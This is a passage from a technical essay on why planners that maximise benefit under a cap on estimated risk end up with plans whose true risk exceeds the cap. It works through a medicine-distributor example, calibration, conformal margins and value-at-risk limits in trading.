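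The planner can check only some of this from its own estimates. If the cheapest accepted schedule has an estimated risk of 0.98% and slightly cheaper ones are rejected at 1.02%, the cap binds and savings rise with estimated risk. The estimates don't show how many of the cheap schedules are truly unsafe, or whether the model's estimates are off in the same way for all of them. The distributor needs evidence from outside the model to find that out, such as records of actual shortages, which must cover lean schedules as well as well-stocked ones.

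## How large the excess risk is

There is no standard figure for how far the chosen plan exceeds the cap, because the excess depends on errors the planner can't see. Three simple models, each with a cap of 1%, show which quantities matter. Their inputs are invented, so the results are illustrations, not measurements of any real planner.

### Plans that can be scaled up to the cap

Suppose the medicine distributor can hand some of its deliveries to an outside haulier. Each delivery handed over saves the same amount of money and adds the same small amount to the chance of a shortage, so that 10,000 deliveries bring the true risk to exactly 1%. K equally reliable hauliers offer this service, but the world model estimates the risk per delivery separately for each. The distributor calculates how many deliveries it could give each haulier before the estimated risk reached 1%, and signs with the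 haulier with the highest number.

If the model estimates a haulier's risk at half its true level, the distributor can give that haulier 20,000 deliveries, and the true risk from those deliveries is 2%. In general, the true risk is the cap multiplied by the factor by which the model underestimates the chosen haulier's risk. The distributor always chooses the haulier whose risk the model underestimates most, because that haulier appears to allow the most deliveries.

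Let the factor for haulier k be exp(s × Z(k)), where the Z(k) are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation one, and s is the typical size of the error on a logarithmic scale. If M is the largest of the K values, then

true risk of the chosen plan = ε × exp(s × M).

Averaging the logarithm of this over many planning problems gives the geometric mean of the true risk, which is ε × exp(s × E[M]).

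When s is 0.5, the model is within a factor of 1.65 of the real risk about two-thirds of the time. For ten hauliers, E[M] is 1.54, so the true risk is about 2.2%. For a hundred, E[M] is 2.51 and the risk is about 3.5%, and for a thousand, E[M] is 3.24 and the risk is about 5.1%. The ordinary average is slightly higher, at about 2.3% for ten hauliers. The plan stays within the cap only if the model overestimates every haulier's risk, which with ten hauliers happens in one of every 1,024 problems.

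| Hauliers (K) | True risk, s = 0.25 | True risk, s = 0.5 | True risk, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 6.9% | 47% |

A risk that is already high can't keep rising in proportion to the number of deliveries, so the largest entries are better read as multiples of a small cap. Doubling s squares the factor by which the true risk exceeds the cap. With a thousand hauliers, halving s from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the true risk about as much as cutting the list to ten of them.

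### Growth with the number of candidates

The true risk rises more slowly as the list gets longer. With s at 0.5, going from ten hauliers to a hundred multiplies it by 1.62, the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 1.44, and the one after that by 1.36. The largest error grows only slightly even when the list gets much longer, because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution.

E[M] has no general formula, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute or approximate it. The best known approximation is √(2 ln K), which grows with K in the right way but is too high. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate that it gives 3.53 for 500 variables instead of the correct 3.04, and they advise against using it unless the number of variables is enormous. The error matters more here because E[M]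 is in an exponent. For a thousand hauliers, the approximation would give a true risk of 6.4% instead of 5.1%. DasGupta et al. suggest estimating E[M] as the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.56/K. For 10,000 variables this gives 3.86, close to the correct value of 3.85.

The square-root formula is still useful as an upper limit. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the expected maximum of K normal variables with standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 ln K), whether or not the variables are independent. So if each haulier's log error is normal with s = 0.5, the geometric mean can't exceed 2.9% for ten hauliers, 4.6% for a hundred or 6.4% for a thousand.

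### Correlated errors

The world model's errors for the hauliers are probably correlated, because the hauliers all use the same roads. To represent this, one can split each error into a shared part and an individual part. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) writes equally correlated normal variables in this way:

X(k) = √ρ × Z(0) + √(1 − ρ) × Z(k),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them and Z(0) is the same for all. The shared part doesn't affect which haulier looks best, and it averages zero. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to obtain the averages and variances of such ranked variables from the independent case.

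Correlation between the errors makes the excess risk smaller on average but harder to predict. For a hundred hauliers with s at 0.5, the geometric mean of the true risk falls from 3.5% with independent errors to 2.4% when ρ is 0.5 and 1.5% when ρ is 0.9. But the distributor has only one world model, so the shared part of its error doesn't average out. When ρ is 0.9, about one model in six has a shared error that raises the true risk to 2.4% or more. With about one in five, the chosen plan stays within the cap, which almost never happens with a hundred independent errors.

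The number of plans on a list can be a poor guide to K. If a thousand plans are small variations on ten designs, and the model makes nearly the same error for every variation on a design, the selection effect is close to that of ten candidates. Adding more variations increases the effect only a little, and less than adding new designs would.

### Candidates that really differ

The hauliers in this model are all equally reliable, which is again the worst case. Suppose instead that the logarithm of their true risk per delivery is normally distributed with standard deviation t. The haulier that seems to allow the most deliveries then owes its position partly to being safer than the others, and the average log error of the chosen haulier falls from s × E[M] to

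s² × E[M] / √(s² + t²).

With a hundred hauliers and s at 0.5, the geometric mean of the true risk is 2.4% when t is 0.5 and 1.8% when t is 1.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found a similar pattern in *Valuing Winners* when they simulated experiments with several treatments. The uncorrected estimate of the winner's value had the least bias when the treatments differed widely, but a corrected estimate did better when the treatments were similar.

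### The true risk of a plan estimated at exactly 1%

When the cap binds, the chosen plan has an estimated risk at or near 1%, so it helps to know the average true risk of such plans. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a risk p. A risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, 1% has −4.60 and 0.1% has −6.91. Log-odds can take any value, so adding a normal error to them never produces a risk below zero or above one.

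Suppose the log-odds of the true risk are normally distributed across plans, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The world model's estimate adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The estimates then have a variance of τ² + σ², of which only τ² comes from real differences between plans. The real share is

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This is the *shrinkage factor*. If an estimate differs from the typical log-odds μ by some amount, on average only a share B of the difference is real. For plans with an estimated risk p̂, the log-odds of the true risk are therefore normally distributed with

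mean = μ + B × (log-odds of p̂ − μ) and variance = B × σ².

Suppose a typical plan has a true risk of 10%, and τ and σ are both 1. Then B is 0.5, so the mean is halfway between −2.20 and −4.60, at −3.40. This converts back to a probability of 3.2%.

The average true risk is higher than that, about 4.0%, because when probabilities are small, a step up in log-odds adds more risk than an equal step down removes. The true log-odds still vary around −3.40 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The risk is 6.4% one standard deviation above −3.40 and 1.6% one standard deviation below, and the average of those two figures is 4.0%. For small risks, this effect multiplies the result by about exp(Bσ²/2), which is 1.28 here.

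The same calculation gives these average true risks for plans estimated at exactly 1%, with τ still at 1:

| Typical true risk | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

When the typical risk is 0.1%, an estimate of 1% is unusually high, and the true risk of plans with that estimate averages less than the cap. Larger errors lower that average further. When the typical risk is also 1%, there is no shrinkage, and the small excess comes entirely from convexity. With σ at 1, about 96% of plans estimated at 1% exceed the cap when the typical risk is 10%, compared with about 5% when it is 0.1%.

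The typical risk used in the formula should be that of plans about as beneficial as the chosen one. If most of the distributor's schedules have a true risk near 0.1% but the cheap ones are typically at 10%, the cheapest schedule that passes should be grouped with the cheap ones. Its expected true risk is then 4.0%, whereas using the typical risk of the whole list would give 0.4%. A planner that knew μ, τ and σ for the right group could use the formula to correct its estimates.

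The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, although it matters in the example of the hauliers. A longer list doesn't change the average true risk of a plan with a given benefit and estimate, but it lets the planner find a more beneficial plan that passes, and if benefit rises with risk, such plans are typically riskier. The hauliers are an extreme case because they are all equally reliable. The true risk depends only on the number of deliveries, and the estimates contain no information about which haulier is safer, so B is zero. A longer list then raises the true risk by leading the distributor to hand over more deliveries.

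### Unsafe plans that pass a short test

The distributor could also exceed the cap without scaling any plan up to it. Suppose its twenty cheapest schedules all have a true risk of 2%, and it tests each one in 200 simulated winters. The simulator is perfect, so the only error is sampling error. A schedule passes if shortages occur in at most two of the 200 winters, or 1%.

A schedule will have four shortages on average. The probabilities of none, one and two are 0.0176, 0.0718 and 0.1458, so it passes with a probability of about 0.235. If the batches of simulated winters are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is

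1 − (1 − 0.235)²⁰ ≈ 0.995.

The distributor therefore almost always chooses a schedule with twice the permitted risk. The schedules that pass have an average estimated risk of 0.77%, so the choice looks comfortably safe.

With 2,000 simulated winters for each schedule, the limit is twenty shortages and the average is forty. Each schedule passes with a probability of about 0.0003, and the chance that any of the twenty passes is below 1%. Ten times as much simulation almost eliminates the mistake here because the true risk of 2% is well above the 1% cap. If the true risk of all twenty schedules were 1.2%, each would pass about 24% of the time, and at least one would pass more than 99% of the time. The distributor would then break the cap as often as with the shorter simulation, though by 0.2 percentage points instead of one.

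Riskier schedules do more harm if they pass, but they pass less often. With 200 simulated winters, at least one of twenty schedules passes about 71% of the time if they all have a true risk of 3%, and about 5% of the time if they all have a true risk of 5%. The average excess over all planning problems, counting zero when no schedule passes, is therefore largest for moderately unsafe schedules: about 1.0 percentage point at a true risk of 2%, 1.4 points at 3% and 0.2 points at 5%. A longer list changes this, because among a thousand schedules with a true risk of 5%, at least one passes about 90% of the time.

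### Very small caps

Planners tend to set the lowest caps for the worst harms, and these caps are the easiest to exceed by a large factor, partly because few rare events appear in a simulation. With 1,000 simulated winters, the typical sampling error is about 9% of the true value for a risk of 10%, 31% for a risk of 1%, and 100% for a risk of 0.1%. A plan with three times the permitted risk almost never passes under a cap of 10%, but it passes about 20% of the time under a cap of 0.1%. Under a cap of 0.01%, a plan can pass only if none of the simulated winters has a shortage, and a plan with ten times the permitted risk passes about 37% of the time.

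General guarantees are also weakest when the cap is low. Kim and Jang prove a bound on the excess risk when choosing from a finite list of strategies, with no assumption about how the strategies' costs are distributed. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of strategies, but it doesn't shrink with the cap. For twenty plans with 200 runs each, it is about 13 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is of little use when the cap is 1%.

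Model error is also often larger for rare harms. A rare disaster usually requires several things to go wrong together, so a world model estimates its probability by multiplying several uncertain numbers. If each number has an independent log error of 0.25, the log error of the product is 0.5 for four numbers and 1 for sixteen.

A very low cap also tends to be further from the risk of the plans the planner would like to choose. In the log-odds calculation with a typical risk of 10% and both standard deviations at 1, a plan estimated right at a 1% cap has an average true risk of 4.0%, four times the cap. A plan estimated right at a 0.1% cap has an average true risk of 1.3%, thirteen times the cap. The stricter cap still makes the hospitals safer and reduces the excess in percentage points, but it divides the estimate by ten and the true risk by only about three.

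### Heavier-tailed errors

All these figures for world-model errors assume that the errors are normally distributed, so very large ones almost never occur. Large errors are more common if the log errors for the hauliers instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation of 0.5. The true risk is then still about 2.2% for ten hauliers, but it is 4.9% for a hundred and 11% for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of hauliers now multiplies the risk by a little over two, and this multiplier doesn't shrink as the list grows.

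DasGupta and colleagues also examine the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The median of the largest of n Cauchy variables grows in proportion to n, from about 4.7 for ten variables to about 459 for a thousand. If a world model's log errors followed this distribution, its estimates would be worthless for a long list.

Heavy-tailed errors can also make very low risk estimates less informative. In the log-odds calculation with normal errors, a fixed share B of any difference from the typical risk is real, however large the difference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this need not hold with other error distributions. Suppose a measurement is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values. Then, as the selection threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the selected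 items approaches the average of all items. If errors in estimated safety meet these conditions, plans with extremely low estimated risks would on average be no safer than typical plans, as measured by the log-odds of their true risk.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that selecting on an imperfect measure is much less harmful with normal errors than with heavy-tailed ones. In one of its heavy-tailed cases, the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, yet selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Both results depend on how the error relates to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the true value are independent. It also has a case in which a very high measurement is more likely to come from a large error than from a high true value,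 but the effect of a heavier tail depends on how the two are related.

A few gross errors are enough to cause trouble at ordinary risk levels, and a wrong assumption of independence, like the one about the two suppliers, can produce them. In an example from Kim and Jang, each stage of a strategy has a 50% chance of incurring a cost, and the budget runs out only if all of them do. With ten stages, that happens about 0.1% of the time if the stages are independent and 50% of the time if either all of them incur a cost or none do, a difference of about seven units of log-odds.

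Suppose the distributor's model makes gross errors of that order, with a standard deviation of 5, on one schedule in a hundred, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the rest. The typical true risk is again 10%, with τ at 1. Among schedules estimated at 1%, only about 2% have gross errors, and the average true risk is 2.0%, not much more than the 1.8% without them. Among schedules estimated at 0.1%, about 91% have gross errors, because hardly any schedule is truly that safe. Their average true risk is about 10.5%, compared with 0.3% without gross errors. A distributor that lowered its cap from 1% to 0.1% and chose a schedule at the new limit would expose the hospitals to about five times the risk.

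## Why accuracy on average does not protect the chosen plan

A developer can check a world model by comparing its estimates with what happened in a broad sample of cases. Even if the two agree, a cap on the model's estimates may not limit the actual risk of the chosen plan, because the model can be right about nearly every plan in the sample and wrong about the one that the planner chooses.

### Three properties of a risk estimate

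A world model is *accurate on average* if the estimated risk p̂ and the true risk p have the same average over all the plans on the list. This is a weak property because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Suppose half the schedules have an estimated risk of 1% and a true risk of 3%, and the other half have an estimated risk of 9% and a true risk of 7%. Both averages are 5%, but a distributor with a 1% cap accepts only the schedules rated 1%, whose true risk is three times the cap.

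A model is *calibrated at each stated value* if this can't happen at any value v:

E[p | p̂ = v] = v.

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) informally describes predictions as calibrated when they are unbiased even conditional on their own value. Calibration holds the estimate fixed and averages over the plans that received it, whereas Smith and Winkler's definition of "unbiased" holds the true value fixed. The estimates in the previous section were unbiased on the log-odds scale but not calibrated, since plans estimated at 1% had an average true risk of 4.0%.

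A model is *calibrated for the chosen plans* if the equation also holds among the plans that the planner ends up with:

E[p | p̂ = v, and the planner chooses the plan] = v.

The distributor needs this property, but calibration at each stated value doesn't provide it. Suppose the model rates many schedules at exactly 1%. Half of them use suppliers with separate factories and have a true risk of 0.1%. The other half use suppliers that share a factory, which the model doesn't account for, and have a true risk of 1.9%. The average is 1%, so the rating is calibrated. If the distributor checked 10,000 past winters, half under each kind of schedule, it would expect 5 shortages with separate factories and 95 with shared ones, matching the 100 that the model predicts.

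Now suppose that suppliers are cheaper when they share a factory. The distributor takes the cheapest schedule rated 1%, so it always chooses one with a shared factory and a true risk of 1.9%. It breaks the cap every time, and data from more past winters with the same mix of schedules would only confirm that the rating is calibrated.

In this example, the price gives information about the risk that the estimate leaves out. A model that also used the price, and was calibrated at each combination of price and estimate, would put the risk of the cheap schedules at 1.9%. The distributor would reject them and choose another schedule, perhaps one whose risk the model underestimates for a different reason. Calibration for the chosen plans therefore depends on the model, the list of plans and the planner's objective. A change in prices can ruin it even if the model and the true risks stay the same.

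### Decision calibration

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) study how to make forecasts reliable for the people who act on them. They consider a company that sells hospitals a model for estimating the probabilities of various skin diseases from a photograph. The hospitals have different treatments and costs, which the company doesn't know when it trains the model.

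Suppose a hospital applies a decision rule δ to the forecast and suffers a loss ℓ that depends on its action and the actual disease Y. Let Ŷ be an imaginary disease drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. The model is *decision calibrated* for a set of loss functions and decision rules if, for every pair of them,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))].

The hospital can calculate the left side before treating anyone, and the right side is its actual average loss. If the equation holds for the rules that are optimal under each loss function in the set, the hospital knows its average loss in advance and can't reduce it by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set.

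Zhao and colleagues prove that several older kinds of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. For example, calibrating only the probability of the most likely disease is equivalent to decision calibration for someone who either names a disease or answers "I don't know", with a fixed penalty for not knowing. Full calibration of all the probabilities protects every user of the forecast, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. If users choose among a limited number of actions, decision calibration needs only polynomially many examples. In tests on skin lesions and everyday images, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

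For a single harm that either happens or doesn't, full calibration means calibration at each stated value. By the same theorem, this protects every chooser who looks only at p̂. A distributor that accepted all the schedules rated 1%, or drew one of them at random, would bear an average risk of 1%. The theorem doesn't cover a distributor that picks the cheapest one, because its rule also uses the price. Zhao and colleagues note that rules using other facts about a case need tools such as multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases. They also warn that the equation applies to averages over a population and guarantees nothing about an individual decision.

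Later work extends the idea but does not remove this difficulty. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although it needs few examples, and proposes alternatives. In *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, Roth and Shi (2024) construct forecasts for a long series of decisions without assuming that the world follows a fixed distribution. The forecasts guarantee diminishing *swap regret* to anyone who acts on them. Swap regret measures how much a person would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. In *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), two forecasters exchange recommended actions, and each must be calibrated conditional on the action the other recommended in the previous round. Conditioning on an action is closer to what a capped planner needs.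 But low swap regret only means that consistently replacing one action with another would not have helped much, and it does not guarantee that the true risk stays below a fixed cap.

### A margin measured on random plans

An obvious response to an unreliable estimate is to add a safety margin based on the model's past errors. Conformal prediction measures a fitted model's errors on held-out cases and uses a high percentile of them as the margin. If the next case is drawn at random from the same source as the held-out cases, the margin covers its error with at least the chosen probability, for any model and any distribution.

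Thind and colleagues examined whether such a margin protects a decision that an optimizer has chosen. They write a constraint as h(x) ≤ 0, where x is a decision and h is a physical quantity such as the shortfall in a reactor's output. The planner doesn't know h, so it uses a learned estimate ĥ. A risk cap has the same form if h is the true risk p minus the cap ε, and ĥ is the estimated risk p̂ minus ε. Violating the physical constraint then corresponds to choosing a plan whose probability of harm is above the cap, and the error h − ĥ equals p − p̂, the amount by which the model underestimates the risk.

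Suppose the distributor knew the true risks of 99 held-out schedules. For 90% coverage, it would subtract each schedule's estimated risk from its true risk and take the 90th smallest difference. If that were 0.3 percentage points, it would accept only schedules with an estimated risk of at most 0.7%, to stay within the 1% cap. The true risk of a new schedule drawn at random would then exceed its estimate by more than 0.3 points at most 10% of the time.

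Thind and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this coverage does not limit how often the chosen decisions break the constraint. For any coverage level and any violation rate from 0 to 100%, there is a problem in which the margin covers random decisions at that level and the chosen decisions break the constraint at that rate.

The proof adds a margin to the earlier example, in which v is how far a schedule cuts the reserve and u is how heavily it relies on one factory, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The true limit is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned constraint ignores u and requires only v ≤ ½, so its error is u − ½. Over random schedules, this error is spread evenly between −½ and +½, and a 90% margin is about 0.4. With this margin, the planner accepts only schedules with v at most 0.1. For a random schedule, the margin is large enough unless u is above 0.9, which happens one time in ten.

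The planner always benefits from a smaller reserve, so it sets v to 0.1. In seasons when relying on one factory saves money, it also sets u to 1, and the total of 1.1 breaks the true constraint. The violation rate is still the share of such seasons, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. A 99% margin lowers v to 0.01, but the total of 1.01 still breaks the constraint. Raising the coverage level makes each violation smaller (0.5 without a margin, then 0.1, then 0.01) but does not reduce their number. Only a margin of 0.5, the largest error in the square, would prevent them all.

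### Why reweighting the data fails

When a model faces different cases from those used to check it, the standard remedy is to give more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new ones. If chosen plans are five times as likely as random plans to have certain features, each held-out case with those features counts five times. Fannjiang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a version of this weighting restores conformal coverage even when the model's predictions influence which cases come up next.

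The remedy requires that random cases sometimes fall wherever the chosen ones do. According to the second result of Thind and colleagues, this condition fails when the learned constraint is active, meaning it holds with exact equality at the chosen decision. In the example, the planner always chooses a point on the line v = 0.1. A line has no area, so a point drawn at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it. Computing the weight would therefore require dividing a positive number by zero.

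In the general proof, the boundaries for different margins don't overlap. Only countably many of them can have a positive probability of containing a random point, since otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than one. The margin equals one of the held-out errors, so if those errors have a continuous distribution, the margin has zero probability of producing one of these boundaries. The obstacle remains if the constraint is active in only some of the planning problems. In one set of tests, the constraint was active at 64% of the chosen settings for a reactor and 70% of those for a chemical plant.

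The result doesn't strictly apply to a finite list such as the distributor's ten thousand schedules, because a random draw can pick the chosen schedule. Reweighting would still be close to useless. If the distributor always chose one of the same ten schedules, each of those would need a weight of 1,000 and all the others a weight of zero. A random sample of 500 schedules would then contain an average of only 0.5 schedules with a nonzero weight.

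### What happened at the chosen settings

Thind and colleagues tested conformal margins on three simulated engineering problems. They trained five models for each and gave the optimizer 200 objectives per model. The margins had a nominal coverage of 90%, and they covered between 89% and 94% of random inputs. These were the average violation rates at the chosen settings:

| Problem | The constraint requires | Without margin | With margin |
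|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | a minimum output of benzene | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | a minimum flow of product | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | a minimum pressure at every junction | 50.7% | 48.5% |

If the chosen settings had resembled random ones, at most about a tenth would have violated the constraint. In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin led to slightly more violations than no margin, partly because several margins were tiny and two were negative, which loosened the constraint. The models already erred on the cautious side at most of their training points, so measurements at random inputs gave little reason to add more caution. A tighter constraint can also send the optimizer to a different part of the boundary, where the model may be less accurate.

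A separate experiment on the reactor and the chemical plant measured coverage directly, in 30 runs with different combinations of model and margin. Coverage on random inputs was at least 89.5% in every run, but coverage at the chosen settings was below 90% in 26 of the 30 runs and as low as 17% in one.

Thind and colleagues tested whether coverage was low at the chosen settings simply because the models were poor near the boundary, where those settings tend to lie. They sampled other points about as close to the boundary that the optimizer had not chosen. In almost every run where they could make the comparison, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower at the chosen settings than at these matched points. This is good evidence that the optimizer selects for the model's errors along the boundary. It also means that giving extra weight to held-out cases near the boundary would not have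 fixed the problem.

Requiring higher coverage helped only partly. With a 99% margin on the reactor, one type of model covered all its chosen settings, but the objective was 20% to 26% worse than with a 90% margin. Coverage for the other type, a neural network, was still 3 to 23 percentage points below 99%.

It is harder to judge how often real planners would see failures of this size. Outside the coverage experiment, Thind and colleagues drew objectives from five families, two of which deliberately steer the optimizer toward inputs where the model is too lenient. This may have raised the violation rates in the table. The coverage experiment used objectives with random weights, so its results do not have this weakness. The remedy Thind and colleagues propose is to calibrate the margin on settings that the optimizer has actually returned.

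### An accurate model with a false promise

Accuracy can also mean that a model's errors are small in almost every case, rather than that they balance out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows that this doesn't protect the chosen plan either. The paper examines the practice of using a fitted model to choose a policy, then using a model again to predict how much the policy will improve outcomes. Analysts defend this practice by arguing that the model is accurate and stable, that treatments were randomly assigned, that the model has the right form, or that they used separate data for choosing and evaluating the policy.

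The paper's first construction is the earlier example, in which the true outcome of a treatment peaks at t₀ but the fitted straight line is highest at 1. Suppose t₀ is 0.99 instead of 0.8, and the analyst has unlimited data from random settings. The line's error is then at most 1.5% of the maximum outcome for 99% of the settings. The planner still chooses 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the maximum and the true outcome is zero. Fitting a second model to separate data doesn't expose the error, because the second model is the same line.

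The paper counts this model as well calibrated because it is so accurate, but that is true only in a loose sense. The model makes its highest prediction at just one setting, where the outcome is zero, so calibration fails at the value the planner acts on. An ordinary check that groups all predictions between 90% and 100% of the maximum would barely detect this, because the average prediction would be about 95% and the average outcome about 91%.

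A more flexible model that can represent the truth can still have this problem, because it needs *regularization*, which pulls uncertain parts of the model toward zero so that it doesn't fit noise. In the paper's second construction, an agency assigns refugees to location A or B. Their outcomes depend only on a personal characteristic x, with an effect of b per unit, so location makes no difference. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so there is too little data from A to tell whether the effect of x is general or specific to B. Regularization splits it evenly between a general effect and a B-specific one. The model therefore predicts an outcome of bx at B but only bx/2 at A, which makes A look better for anyone with a negative x. If x has a standard normal distribution, the predicted gain from sending those people to A averages about 0.2b per person, but the true gain is zero. As the data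 grow, the model's average error on past cases can shrink to zero while a false gain of at least 0.13b remains.

A risk model could fail in the same way. If the distributor had rarely used one type of schedule, regularization might halve the estimated effect of cold weather on that schedule's risk, and it would look safest in the coldest winters.

### The dispute over refugee matching

The practice that the paper criticizes is common. The paper's survey of articles published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 found 55 that fitted a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. All but two used a model to evaluate the improvement, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose the decision. The most common justification was accuracy, given in 25 articles.

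The paper's main empirical test is a simulation of refugee placement in the United States. Earlier studies had reported that algorithms could raise refugees' employment by 22% to 75% by matching them to suitable places. The simulation copies the published proportions of ages, nationalities and locations, but a refugee's chance of a job depends separately on the person and on the place, so no matching can raise total employment when every location is full. The models were trained on 33,000 simulated refugees and then assigned 1,000 new ones to 43 locations. The type of model used in one of the earlier studies predicted a gain of around 60%. Two other types predicted smaller gains, which were also false. Re-estimating the gain with models fitted to resampled data didn't help with one type, reduced the error with another and nearly removed it with the third, though not in every version of the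 simulation.

This shows that the method can report a large gain where none exists. According to the paper, it doesn't show that the real gains are false. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the real data. They estimated the gain without an outcome model, using the actual employment of refugees who had happened to go to the place the algorithm would have picked, weighted by how likely each placement had been. The original model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. The model-free estimate was 14.2 points, and two methods that use real outcomes to correct the model's predictions gave 9.6 and 10.8 points.

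Bansak and colleagues find no evidence of a winner's curse in their results. The estimates support this, but not very firmly, because the 95% interval for the model-free estimate runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points, which is too wide to detect a moderate exaggeration. On a newer dataset, the model predicted 8.4 points and the model-free estimate was 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

They suggest that regularization may have protected them from the optimizer's curse. Their models pull predictions for different places toward each other, and so may understate the benefit of the best matches. Regularization may have shrunk real differences between places here, although it created a false one in the example with locations A and B. Some of their models are also Bayesian, meaning they combine the data with a prior assumption about what is typical. If the prior is reasonable, their predictions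 remain correct on average even for the options that an optimizer selects.

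## Risk limits in finance

Banks limit the estimated risk of their traders' positions and reward the traders for profit. Traders, like the medicine distributor, therefore seek the most gain within a cap on estimated risk. By the late 1990s, financial researchers were studying how this affects the risk estimates. Because markets produce new returns every day, the researchers could also compare the estimates with actual results.

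### Value-at-risk limits

*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. A portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of £1 million should lose more than £1 million on one day in a hundred. A trader with a VaR limit of £1 million may hold any portfolio with an estimated VaR up to that amount. This limit caps the estimated probability of losing more than £1 million in a day at 1%.

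A portfolio's risk is usually estimated from past returns, and the estimate is slightly too low even when it played no part in choosing the portfolio. According to the Risk.net article *See the error of your VARs*, sampling error in the estimated volatility can make a 95% VaR behave like a 93% or 94% VaR.

MacRae and Watkins, in *A Disaster Waiting to Happen*, explain why traders make the error much larger. A trader's bonus typically rises with profits but doesn't fall below zero after losses, so the trader gains from higher risk as well as higher returns. Within a VaR limit, traders put as much money as they can into trades with a high expected return and a low estimated VaR. This has the same effect as running an optimization program, even if the bank never runs one. If the VaR model understates the risk of a particular trade, many traders will take it, and portfolios that look separate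 can then lose money at the same time.

VaR limits also don't restrict how large losses beyond the VaR can be, a weakness unrelated to estimation error. *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management* describes work by John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo, who found that neither VaR limits nor limits on a related measure, expected shortfall, restrain traders who seek risk. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* argues that similar earlier criticisms of VaR do not apply if the firm keeps re-evaluating the limit as trading goes on.

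### Traders who know the errors

Traders often know where a VaR estimate is wrong, because they know which past data it came from. For example, a currency pegged to the dollar may have barely moved for 200 days. The estimated VaR of a position in that currency is then close to zero, even if every trader expects the government to give up the peg soon.

Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, pointed out that a trader who knows the errors in her VaR estimates can choose portfolios whose VaR is underestimated, and so take more risk than the limit is meant to allow. They also considered a trader who doesn't know the errors but relies on the estimated covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's return varies and how each pair of returns moves together. They calculated the bias under three assumptions about the trader's motives and behaviour. The VaR estimates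 were too low on average in all three cases, and in some circumstances the bias was very large. They also used the distribution of the biases to suggest a way to adjust the estimates.

The size of the bias depends on the ratio of the number of assets, N, to the number of past returns for each asset, T. *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (El Karoui, 2010) provides a simple case. Suppose the assets' returns are independent of one another and have the same variance. Then all portfolios with the same sum of squared positions have the same true variance. Their estimated variances differ by chance, and the lowest is only about (1 − √(N/T))² times the true variance.

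A trader who knew the true covariance matrix could find an equally large underestimate in any market with normally distributed returns, because she could recombine the assets into independent portfolios of equal volatility. If she looked for the portfolio with the greatest underestimate, she would get

true volatility / estimated volatility ≈ 1 / (1 − √(N/T)).

With 100 assets and 200 past returns, this is about 3.4. Real traders know less than this, so the figure is an upper limit.

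However, an optimizer can sometimes reach the same limit without any information about the errors. MacRae and Watkins simulated 5 to 50 independent, equally volatile assets and picked the portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility. With two past returns per asset, the true volatility was typically 2.5 to 3.5 times the estimate. With ten, the estimate was about 30% too low, close to the 32% given by the formula. When all the portfolios are equally risky, the one with the lowest estimate has the largest underestimate, as with the equally reliable hauliers.

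### A formula for optimized portfolios

Most investors also want returns, which leaves an optimizer less freedom to pick portfolios whose risk is underestimated. In *Second Order Risk* (2009), Peter Shepard, a researcher at the risk-modelling company MSCI Barra, derived the size of the bias in this case. The paper begins with two assets, each with a true volatility of 10%. A manager who looks at ten past returns of each and buys the one that seems less volatile will estimate its volatility at 8.7% on average.

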